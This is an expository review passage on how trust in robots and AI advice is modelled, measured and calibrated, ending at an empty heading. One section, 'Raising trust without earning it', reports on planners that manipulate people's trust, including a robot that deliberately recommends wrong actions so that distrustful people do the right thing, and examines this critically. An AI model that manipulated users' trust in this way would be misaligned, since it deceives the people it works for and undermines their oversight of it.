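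At each step, the program raises or lowers its previous estimate of the supervisor's trust according to how well the robot has performed, then revises it based on what the supervisor did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance her trust is high, and that a supervisor takes over in 10% of intervals when her trust is high and 50% when it is low. If she takes over, the probability of high trust drops to 32%. If she doesn't, it rises to 81%. The real model uses many levels of trust instead of two and has separate settings for each user.

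Xu reports that OPTIMo predicted trust more accurately than several earlier methods. But the model uses reliance as evidence of trust, so a supervisor who takes over because she is bored would seem to distrust the robot. Separate settings for each supervisor can allow for someone who always intervenes a lot, but they help less when her workload suddenly changes.

### Counting good and bad experiences

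Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model that needs only the robot's record of successes and failures. It keeps two running totals, α (alpha) for good experience and β (beta) for bad:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different one to β. The two totals define a beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is, and the formula gives its average. Here is how trust changes if a success has a weight of 1 and a failure has a weight of 3:

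| Event | Good experience | Bad experience | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 5 | 0.62 |
| One success | 9 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Eleven more successes | 20 | 5 | 0.80 |

It takes twelve successes to make up for one failure. In the model, trust also becomes more stable as experience builds up. If the person had started with 80 units of good experience and 20 of bad, the same failure would have lowered trust only to 0.78.

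A success can change trust more than a failure does, even when the model gives failures more weight. For someone who starts with 2 good units and 8 bad ones, a success raises trust by 0.07 and a failure lowers it by only 0.05, because there is little trust left to lose. The weights also determine where trust eventually settles. With these weights, trust in a robot that succeeds 90% of the time approaches 0.75. If trust were an estimate of reliability, this person would end up underestimating the robot, and more experience with it would not correct the error.

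### Predicting ratings the model has not seen

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. Participants steered the drones with a joystick and checked images for threats, with help from an imperfect detector, and rated their trust after every trial. For each person, the model learned typical starting totals and weights from the other 38 people. It then received that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, and predicted the rest.

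Guo and Yang's model had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for OPTIMo. This is a better test than a fit to old data, but it put OPTIMo at a disadvantage. To give all three models the same inputs, Guo and Yang removed the information about people's interventions, which is much of what distinguishes OPTIMo.

The beta model also still needed people to rate their trust. Its error was 0.059 when they gave a rating every two trials and 0.085 when they gave one every 25. Guo and Yang did not compare the model with simply assuming that trust had stayed the same since the last rating. Most people's ratings settled during the experiment, so that assumption might have predicted trust well.

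People varied widely around the average, and Guo and Yang sorted them into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust much as the model predicted, "oscillators" reported trust that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout. The sorting used the model's prediction error, so "oscillator" partly means someone whose trust the model predicts badly. Some oscillators may have been reacting to something the model leaves out, such as whether the detector had missed a threat or raised a false alarm.

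For most people, failures had a larger weight than successes, in line with Yang and colleagues' findings from their picture-recognition task. The model treats each experience as either a success or a failure, but in many real tasks a robot can do a job slowly or clumsily without failing. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) proposes scoring the robot continuously and updating trust at each moment of the task.

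### When reliability changes

Guo and Yang assumed that the robot's reliability never changes, and their model reacts slowly if it does. For the person in the table, 100 more trials at 90% reliability would bring trust to 0.75. If the robot then failed five times in a row, trust would drop only to 0.68. The same five failures at the start would have lowered it to 0.32. Real users would probably react more strongly to a sudden breakdown, because they would suspect that their old experience no longer applied.

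In colour-identification experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues, people's trust in an aid fell even as its reliability gradually improved from 50%. In the first experiment, 98 people did 300 trials and rated their trust every ten trials. The aid's reliability changed by ten percentage points after every 50 trials, rising for one group and falling from 100% for the other.

When the aid got worse, trust rose slightly at first and fell only after a delay. When it got better, people's answers became more accurate even though their trust fell. Many people probably couldn't tell that the aid had improved, because the experimenters never told them whether an answer was right, and the image appeared for only 1.2 seconds with a 51 to 49 split between blue and orange squares. In the second experiment, the people who started with a 70% reliable aid, and whose trust later rose, trusted it less during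 the first 50 trials than people with a 50% reliable aid had.

Reliability also affected trust more when people were more confident in their own ability, perhaps because they felt better able to judge the aid. Gao and Lee's equations don't include this effect, since self-confidence in them affects only the choice between modes.

In the similar experiment by Holland and colleagues, people used a more reliable aid more but did not trust it more. A program designed to infer trust from use would have wrongly estimated higher trust as the aid improved.

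*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* examined people's estimates of reliability instead of their trust. Participants used automated advice to classify ships. In one experiment, the advice was right 90% of the time for one group and 60% for the other over the first 40 decisions, then 75% for both. Across three experiments, the best explanation was that people correct their estimate by a fraction of each error, and that the fraction grows when reliability seems to be changing. This resembles Gao and Lee's belief equation, except that b changes as the person learns. It also suggests that a beta model should gradually give less weight to old experience, although people differed widely in how they learned.

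Trust can recover much faster than the beta example implies. In the driving study *How Can I Trust You?*, the trust of 20 people fell after an automation failure but was rising again within ten seconds of the end of a second failure. In models that count trials, it is not obvious how many successes ten seconds of uneventful driving should count as.

### Planning around trust

A robot can use an estimate of trust to choose its next action. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Planning with trust for human-robot collaboration*, built a planner for a robot that clears a table of plastic bottles and a wine glass while a person watches and can intervene. They used a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method of planning when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's trust. The planner keeps a probability for each level of trust, predicts how each action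 would change that trust, and chooses the action with the best expected result over the whole task.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot earns 10 points for clearing the glass and none if the person stops it. A person with little trust would stop it 60% of the time, but one who has watched it clear three bottles would stop it only 20% of the time. The robot would then earn an average of 4 points for the glass if it went for it first, and 8 if it cleared the bottles first. The bottles are worth the same in either order, so the robot should start with them.

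In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018), the robot's planner chose to start with the bottles and to reach for the glass only when its estimate of trust was high enough. A planner that maximized only immediate reward went straight for the glass, and people with low initial trust intervened. In experiments with 201 people online and 20 people beside a real robot, planning around trust improved the team's performance.

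Later planners cover other decisions. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) uses a similar method to decide when a robot should ask its supervisor for help. In *ToP-ToM* (2023), a robot learns its strategy from simulated people whose trust follows a beta distribution. Training on simulated people takes little effort, but the robot may then do badly with a real disbeliever or oscillator.

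### A testbed with people and a simulation without them

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) tried to measure both sides of calibration, trust and trustworthiness, while 15 people used a chatbot for tasks in hiring, finance or law. One running score estimated each person's trust, giving about 85% of the weight to whether they accepted the chatbot's answers and the rest to their ratings. A second score estimated the chatbot's trustworthiness from a researcher's notes on its faults and improvements. If the gap between the scores exceeded a set limit, the system displayed a warning or reassurance, and a hidden researcher sometimes changed the instructions to the chatbot.

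The researchers recorded 25 occasions when the chatbot's performance got worse, and the human trust score did not change on 16 of them. Some people may have missed the faults, and others may have noticed them but still accepted the answer, which would barely have changed a score based mainly on acceptance. When the system rated people's trust as too high, a warning alone left their score unchanged on 21 of 26 occasions.

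The comparison between the two scores was also unsound. The chatbot's score began at 0.925, its underlying model's result on a general knowledge test, while people's scores averaged 0.658. The system therefore classed all 15 people as undertrusting before they had asked any questions. Ding and colleagues say their findings describe the testbed rather than users in general, which is right given the small sample and hand-picked interventions.

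*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulated teams of 2 to 10 humans and robots, using fixed rules for how success, failure and communication change trust. It had no human participants. The team with an unreliable robot ended with the highest trust, 73 out of 100, but completed only 33% of its tasks. The most productive team had the lowest trust, at 38.

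These results show that trust and output don't always rise and fall together under Kalluri's rules, but they can't show how often this happens in real teams. Within the simulation, reliability raised trust more than any other factor, so something else about the unreliable robot's team must have kept trust high. Kalluri had also expected, based on experiments, that failures would lower trust more than successes raised it, but the rules didn't reproduce this pattern. Rittenberg's participants provide better evidence that trust and performance can move in different directions, because they became more accurate as their trust fell.

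### Raising trust without earning it

In the CRiDiT sessions, explanations that added background without correcting anything raised the human trust score on 7 of 10 occasions, even though the chatbot's answers were no better. A machine that could predict such effects might choose whatever raised trust with the least effort.

The table-clearing robot raises the same concern. A person who has seen it move three bottles safely has learned that it can handle bottles, but much less about how it handles glass. Moving the bottles first reassures people who worry needlessly about the glass, but it would have the same effect if the robot were clumsy with glass and the worry were justified.

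One defence is that the planner's goal is good teamwork, with trust only a means to it, so a robot that predicts it would break the glass should leave it to the person. Chen and colleagues also found signs that maximising trust for its own sake may not improve performance. This defence holds only if the robot estimates its own skill accurately and its designers chose a goal that the user shares.

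Even a planner with a good goal may manipulate people. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) considers people who do the opposite of what a robot recommends when they distrust it. The robot can get them to do the right thing by recommending the wrong one, and in simulation the best strategy included deliberately manipulating their trust. Adding a reward for gaining trust corrected this with little loss of performance. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) offers a way to add such a reward while limiting how much performance the team can lose. Both methods discourage a robot from sacrificing trust, but they also give it more reason to seek trust it hasn't earned.

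A more direct answer is to aim for accurate trust. In *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) criticise most computational models for reducing trust to reliability and ignoring Lee and See's other two grounds, process and purpose. In their framework, a person holds several possible mental models of the machine, each attributing certain goals and abilities to it, and trust depends on how likely the person thinks the machine is to do a particular job to a given standard. Trust is appropriate when this estimate equals the true likelihood, so a robot aiming for appropriate trust would sometimes have to lower a person's trust.

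Zahedi and colleagues found in experiments with people that changing their beliefs about a machine changed their trust in it, so a designer could also use the method to mislead. The method also works only if the machine can calculate its true chance of success. The designer could instead display that figure, as Lee and See had recommended, and let the person decide.

Xu's robots switched to more conservative control when their estimate of a person's trust dropped. Xu tested this method on drones, wheeled robots and autonomous cars. It is closer to earning trust, because the person sees the robot behave differently before trusting it again, although a cautious robot can still be incompetent. Researchers could measure the danger of unearned trust directly by giving the table-clearing planner to a robot that often breaks glasses and counting how many people still stop it after watching it move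 the bottles.

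## Trust in advice from machine learning and language models (2018 to 2026)

Muir and Moray's operators trained for seven sessions on one simulated plant, but people who use chatbots usually have no training and may ask about a rash one minute and a tax return the next. As AI systems reached such users, computer scientists adopted the idea of calibrated trust from automation research. Most of their experiments test whether people can tell good advice from bad.

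### From machines to single answers

*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of appropriate trust in computing to the 1990s. At a 1994 conference, Bauhs and Cooke reported that information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Interest in appropriate trust grew slowly until about 2012 and quickly after that.

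Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, wanted people to trust or distrust an AI system case by case. In Lee and See's terms, this is trust with high resolution. Machine learning makes this possible in principle because a model can often attach a probability to each prediction, so a user can follow the model when the probability is high and rely on their own judgement when it is low.

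Older automation typically followed fixed rules that engineers wrote for a well-defined task, whereas AI systems derive their rules from data, as Schrills and Franke point out in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026). Engineers could warn drivers that a radar cruise control might not work properly in snow, but the developers of a neural network often can't say in advance which inputs it will get wrong. Schrills and Franke still regard AI as a continuation of automation. People may not know when a heater controlled by a neural network will come on, but they had the same problem with older controllers.

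Errors are harder to spot in a language model's answer than on a pump's display, which shows a single flow rate. The answer may contain a dozen claims, some correct and some invented, all written in the same fluent style.

### Who studies trust in AI

Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, collected 1,156 articles from 2000 to 2023 that measured people's trust in AI. About 58% came from technical fields such as computer science and robotics, and only 3% from human factors, the field that had produced most of the theory. Researchers in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom wrote more than half of the articles.

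These researchers cite the older work often:

| Older work | Share of the articles that cite it |
|---|---|
| Lee and See (2004) | 25.9% |
| Hancock and colleagues (2011) | 16.4% |
| Mayer and colleagues (1995) | 14.5% |
| Jian and colleagues (2000) | 13.5% |
| Hoff and Bashir (2015) | 12.1% |
| Parasuraman and Riley (1997) | 10.0% |

They use its theories much less. Benk and colleagues read the 128 most-cited articles closely and found that 44% applied no theoretical model. Only six tested hypotheses drawn from a theory of trust. About two-thirds measured trust just once, so they could not show how it changes with experience. The most-cited article, "Why Should I Trust You?", presents a method for explaining a model's predictions but never defines trust.

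### Trust that trustworthiness causes

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue that a person always trusts an AI system to do something in particular, such as give correct answers, keep data private or treat racial groups equally. They call this a contract. The system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract, and a person trusts the system if they believe it can and accept the risk that it won't.

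Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose a doctor trusts a diagnostic program because it has an elegant interface. Its developers had a large budget, which paid for both the interface and an accurate model. The doctor's trust may match the program's accuracy, but it is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. Jacovi and colleagues say that others sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", but trust like the doctor's can be calibrated without being warranted.

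They describe two sources of warranted trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing that the system reasons as the user thinks it should, as when a patient trusts a doctor who cites respectable studies. Extrinsic trust comes from results, such as a long record of correct diagnoses. An explanation produces intrinsic trust only if the user understands it and already has some idea of what good reasoning on the subject looks like, which many people who ask a chatbot for medical advice lack.

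The definition leads to a test in which the experimenter measures trust, makes the system better or worse, and measures trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it counts as warranted. This is better than asking people once how much they trust a system, but the direction of the change has to count as well. In the colour-identification experiments by Rittenberg and colleagues, some people's trust fell while their aid improved, and the size of the change alone would make that trust look warranted.

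Jacovi and colleagues also argue that trust requires risk. An experiment in which people label film reviews and lose nothing when they make a mistake therefore doesn't measure trust as they define it. Zhang and colleagues paid participants five cents for each correct prediction and deducted two cents for each wrong one, so their participants faced a small risk.

### Own answer, advice, final answer

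In the usual experiment, a person answers a question alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Researchers count accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a finer pair of measures, which use the person's first answer as well:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI is right.
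- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they started out right and the AI is wrong.

Suppose that a person is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and an AI system on 80%, and that their errors are independent. In 100 questions, the results would be:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 |

The person, the AI or both are right on 94 of the 100 questions, so a person who always knew which answer to choose would score 94%. Following the AI every time gives 80%. The difference comes entirely from the 38 questions on which they disagree. The AI is right on 24 of these and the person on the other 14. Someone who switches to the AI's answer on 18 of the 24 and keeps their own on 7 of the 14 scores 81%, one point more than the AI. Someone who tosses a coin at each disagreement scores 75% on average.

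Real errors are rarely independent, because cases that are hard for a person are often hard for the AI too. If all 20 of the AI's errors fell among the person's 30, even a person who always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's would be right only 80% of the time. When both are wrong on a yes-or-no question, they also agree, so nothing prompts the person to look again.

### Confidence scores, explanations and forced reflection

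Researchers first hoped that showing more information about each of a model's answers would help people decide when to trust it. Zhang and colleagues asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Some were shown how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people. This improved the calibration of their trust, which rose and fell with the model's confidence, but it did not make their final predictions more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that any gain in accuracy depends on whether the person has information the model lacks, since learning that a prediction is uncertain is little help to someone who is just as unsure of the answer.

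In a second experiment, explanations of single predictions had no noticeable effect on calibration. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in earlier studies that had seemed more encouraging, the AI was nearly always much better than the people, so anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their scores. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with help, while the AI scored 87% by itself.

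Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, and tested 1,626 users on beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions from a law school entrance exam. People with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone. Explaining the AI's answers did not significantly improve people's accuracy compared with showing only its confidence score. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Dzindolet's soldier-spotting experiments had shown much the same danger with a far simpler aid.

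*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing functions", interface features that make people reason analytically before they accept advice. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But people did better with designs they trusted and liked less, so a company that chose its design by user ratings could end up with one that encourages mistakes. The features also mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, who may have needed the help least.

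Explanations have continued to disappoint. In an experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people's accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw its explanation, but their confidence rose over the course of the task. The experimenters had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so most would probably have done much better by always following it. The odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation were about 42% lower for each extra point of confidence people had in their own first answer. This fits Lee and Moray's equation, in which self-confidence counts against using the automation.

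### Are people and AI better together?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference.

What did matter was who was better to begin with. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and if the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from one set of experiments with the same interface:

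| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This fits the figures, though few of the experiments tested it directly. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the combinations, because the higher of two measured scores tends to reflect some good luck as well as ability, which inflates the standard they have to beat.

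Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, because few researchers tested the AI by itself. The agents may also have made errors, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

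The more accurate an AI is, the less a person can improve on its answers. Suppose the AI is right 98% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. If the person always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's, the score would rise only to 99.4%. If they overruled the AI at random in one disagreement out of ten, it would drop to about 95%. In such a case, a person's judgement is worth including only if they intervene rarely and for good reasons, or know something that the measure of accuracy leaves out.

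Feedback might improve that judgement. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the correct answers as they went along. The typical experiment lasted one session of about 30 trials, with no practice. When people received explanations but no feedback, human-AI teams did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.31). When people received both, the teams appeared to do better (g = 0.30), although the 95% interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero.

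This makes sense, because a person can't learn which explanations to believe without finding out which answers were wrong. But none of the experiments compared the same task with and without feedback, so something else about the ten papers could explain the difference. Muir and Moray's operators got constant feedback from whether the milk came out pasteurised, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about a rash may never learn whether the answer was right.

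### Showing a language model's doubts

A language model can express uncertainty about a whole answer, a step in its reasoning or a single word. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared these three approaches with 192 people, none of whom worked in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from written answers by GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that is now well behind the best. Half of the model's answers were wrong, and participants could check them by following links or searching the web.

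One group saw no indication of the model's uncertainty. The second saw a single score for the answer, and the third saw a diagram with a score for each claim and the arguments for and against it. The fourth saw words coloured red where the model's confidence had been lower.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
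| Score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Colour on each word | 73.0% | 64.8% |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Colouring the words made people agree with the model more, the opposite of what a warning should do, and there was no sign that this happened only when its answers were correct. One possible reason is that a few red words make the rest of the answer look reliable.

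The diagram left agreement about the same, but people who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and followed fewer links. They were also less confident in their own answers. People seem to have studied the diagram instead of checking the facts. That would be reasonable if the scores were accurate, but Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident even when they are wrong. Users therefore also have to decide whether to trust the uncertainty display.

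People also receive AI advice through a human expert. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 people plan a university timetable with a simulated adviser. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid course. An AI assistant then caught the mistake, either when the adviser asked it to check or through automatic monitoring. In versions without AI, the adviser found the mistake in a rule book. Every participant ended up with a valid timetable.

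The mistake lowered trust in the adviser and willingness to use them again, even though it did no harm. People who saw the AI catch the mistake did not trust the AI significantly more than people who saw no mistake. The "perfect automation" schema might explain this, because people who already expect a machine to be right have little reason to trust it more when it is. The AI also never failed, and each person saw it only once, so they had little basis for judging whether it was reliable or had just been lucky.

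An adviser who reads these results might prefer to have the AI check the work before the client sees it. The client would then trust the adviser more, but for a reason unrelated to the adviser's skill. By Jacovi and colleagues' definition, some of that trust would be unwarranted.

### Measuring reliance with decision theory

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that counting over-reliance can be misleading. If an AI system is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of case, following it is sensible, and a person who does so in one of the other 5% of cases has not made an error of judgement. Guo and colleagues therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and knows the odds.

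They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the final choice is the AI's answer. The baseline is the score of the person or the AI alone, whichever is higher, and the benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. They then divide a person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − best possible score at the person's reliance level) / (benchmark − baseline)

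discrimination loss = (best possible score at that level − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

Suppose again that a person is right 70% of the time and an AI 80% of the time, but that the AI now marks half of its answers as confident. It is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI's confident answers, uses the person's answers for the rest, and scores 82.5%.

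| Strategy | Reliance level | Score | Reliance loss (points) | Discrimination loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 42% | 82.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Always follow the AI | 100% | 80% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Follow the AI at random in 42% of disagreements | 42% | 74.2% | 0 | 8.3 |

The losses are in percentage points and have not been divided by the 2.5-point difference between baseline and benchmark. The person in the last row relies on the AI exactly as often as they should but does worst. The example also shows why confidence scores may improve calibration without doing much for accuracy. Even someone who used them perfectly would gain only 2.5 points over following the AI blindly. They could not reach the 94% from the earlier example, because nothing on the screen shows which of the two is right.

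Guo and colleagues reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' data on law school questions and found that people followed the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Explanations should therefore help people tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, and raising or lowering trust overall would achieve little.

The main estimates probably exaggerate this loss. Nearly every question in such an experiment is different, so the researchers cannot work out the odds for each kind of question. Their main method assumes that the ideal decision-maker knows the right answer to each one, so the estimated loss includes errors that people had no way to avoid. Guo and colleagues recognise the problem and report that their conclusions also held under a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

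### When nobody knows the right answer

All of this assumes that each question has a right answer. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) argue that calibration is useful only for such well-defined problems, which decision theorists call small worlds. In a large world, people don't know all the options or consequences, and may not be sure what they want.

Their example is a hiker at a fork in a trail, with fog on both paths and a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, and the tool is right about the distance, so her trust in it is well calibrated. But the path has no trees for shelter, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. She could instead have waited, turned back or called a more experienced hiker, and an experiment that records only whether she followed the advice would miss these options.

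Benk and Sokol add that the standard for good advice can shift while someone uses an AI system, because the conversation may change what that person wants. They would like AI systems to help people choose their goals and their method of deciding, as well as an option.

Benk and Sokol anticipate the reply that researchers just need a better formula, such as the one from Guo and colleagues. They answer that the formula works only once someone has settled the options, the odds and the payoffs, which is the hard part in a large world. Two of Guo's co-authors on that paper, Jessica Hullman and Jason Hartline, firmly took the opposite side in 2025 with Alex Kale. According to Benk and Sokol, the three argue that without such a framework, researchers can describe what people do but cannot rigorously determine what people should have done. Benk and Sokol object that this requirement rules out the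 most interesting decisions.

Both sides have a point, but Benk and Sokol have not yet offered a way to measure success. They would judge a decision by how well the process fitted the person's goals, and they admit that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful. The idea of a contract also answers part of their example, because the hiker could trust the tool to find the shorter path but the contract did not cover safety. A tool that displayed this limit would have helped her more than one that was only right about the distance.

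Supervising a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software largely by itself, involves both kinds of problem. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to make an online shop's checkout faster. Tests can show whether the new code works and how fast it runs, so the programmer's trust in the agent on those points can be well or badly calibrated. The large-world questions include whether speed was the right goal and whether the new design will be hard to maintain next year.

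A programmer's work with an agent is also closer to Sheridan's supervisory control than to an experiment with one piece of advice per question. Researchers could learn little about whether programmers trust their agents too much by counting interruptions, because a good supervisor of a good agent would rarely interrupt. They would also need to know how many of the interrupted runs were going wrong, and how many faulty runs the programmer let through.

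## From automation to AI teammates (2010 to 2026)

A coding agent may ask questions, suggest a different goal and change its plan when the programmer supervising it changes hers, so "supervisor" describes only part of her job. Some researchers call such a pair a team and have revised the models of trust to fit. Much of their evidence comes from studies of simulated military drones, and most of it predates the language models behind today's agents.

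### Giving up levels of autonomy

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, argued against levels of automation in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It found that commanders and operators did not trust unmanned systems to work as intended in all situations. Troops had often first learned to use the equipment in combat. The armed forces also made too little use of functions that already worked, such as automatic take-off and landing. This looks like disuse, although the board blamed poor design and rushed deployment as well as distrust.

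The board had reviewed many military studies of levels of autonomy and advised the Department of Defense to abandon the concept of levels. One reason was that a system can be at several levels at once, as when a drone holds its course without help while a person approves every change of target. Another was that the right division of work changes during a mission. Thinking in levels had also led designers to concentrate on the computer instead of on how it works with its operator. The board wanted designers to state which functions belong to the person and which to the computer, at each phase of a mission and each rank of command.

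The four types of automation from 2000 had already dealt with part of the first complaint, since each type has its own level. They did not resolve the second, because a designer could still choose a level for each type and leave it fixed.

### Designing for interdependence

The board's report prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues to write *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, about common misconceptions of autonomy. Two of these researchers were already working on an alternative. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) argues that dividing a job into tasks and assigning each to a person or a machine leaves out coordination, which is often the hardest part.

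Their example is a blind person with a guide dog. The dog finds a safe path because the person can't see, but the person then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Each remedy for a dependency can create another, and the designer has to provide for both. Some dependencies are "hard", meaning the job is impossible without them, and others are "soft", meaning they offer a chance to do it better.

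Johnson and colleagues conclude that partners need to be observable, predictable and directable. Lee and See had covered much of the first two when they asked designers to show what automation does and how it works. Directability adds to this because an operator who can correct a robot halfway through a task needs less trust in it than one who can only switch it on or off.

The researchers used their method in a 2013 robotics contest with 26 teams from eight countries. Because the teams also differed in skill and software, the contest could show that a whole system worked, but not that designing for interdependence made the difference.

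### What makes a machine a teammate

Schelble, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review that others usually cite under the name of its co-author Thomas O'Neill, set out conditions for a human-AI team. At least one person and one autonomous agent must depend on each other in working towards a shared goal. Each must have a distinct role, and the people must recognise the agent as a member of the team. The agent must also be able to carry out an action once a person approves it, which is step five on Sheridan's list. (The levels that the Defense Science Board wanted to drop therefore survive in the definition.)

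By this standard, an aid that only gives advice is not a teammate, so most experiments on advice from machine learning fall outside the definition, even when their titles suggest collaboration.

Another article with the main title *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, by Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), lists five requirements for people and machines to work as a team. The machine must have agency, meaning the ability and authority to act for itself. It must communicate, and its messages must convey what it intends to do. People and machine must share a mental model, which is an understanding of the task, the equipment and each other's strengths. They must also depend on each other.

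Lyons and colleagues compare an autopilot with a robot wingman. A pilot sets a heading on the autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, but would hesitate to fly a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted colleague. The pilot can easily verify what the autopilot does, but has to believe that the wingman will protect him when he is too busy to check. In Lee and See's terms, trust in the wingman depends more on purpose and cannot rest on performance alone.

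The evidence on what leads people to see a machine as a teammate is fairly weak. When researchers asked workers about technology they considered intelligent, about a third called it a teammate. In another study, people read stories about machines with more or fewer qualities of a teammate. They felt more committed to machines that depended on others, communicated richly and focused on the team. Stories can show what people think they would want, but someone who likes a talkative machine in a story may not want one while busy at work.

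### Experiments with synthetic teammates

Schelble and colleagues found 76 experimental articles that met their definition, after excluding physical robots. All 76 used simulations, and 57 concerned military or emergency tasks. In 45, the team was one person and one agent. All-human teams nearly always did better than mixed teams.

Eighteen of the articles used the same simulated drone crew. A navigator sends the pilot information about each target, the pilot and photographer agree on a height and speed that suit the camera, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good enough. In one experiment, a computer model of human thinking filled one of the three seats. These crews did as well as crews of three novices but worse than crews with an expert in that seat. The program sent less information without being asked, so its teammates had to request it. In a later experiment with the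 same task, crews with a synthetic member processed targets more slowly and took longer to respond to changes.

In some experiments, the agent was a person pretending to be a machine, a setup called the Wizard of Oz method. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2019) used this method with drone crews in *Understanding the role of trust in human-autonomy teaming*. Crews that performed badly trusted the supposed agent less than other crews did, and trust in the agent also declined over time. The comparison between crews can't show whether bad results lowered trust or low trust made crews coordinate badly.

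Lewandowsky and colleagues had used the opposite deception, telling people that an automatic pump controller was another operator. Both deceptions can show how beliefs about a partner affect trust. But a hidden person can make sense of a garbled message or an unexpected problem in ways that few programs of the time could, so experiments with a hidden person provide little evidence of how people would trust a real machine with its weaknesses. The total of 76 articles therefore overstates the evidence on working autonomous agents. The search also ended in 2020, before conversational language models were in wide use.

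### Repairing trust after a failure

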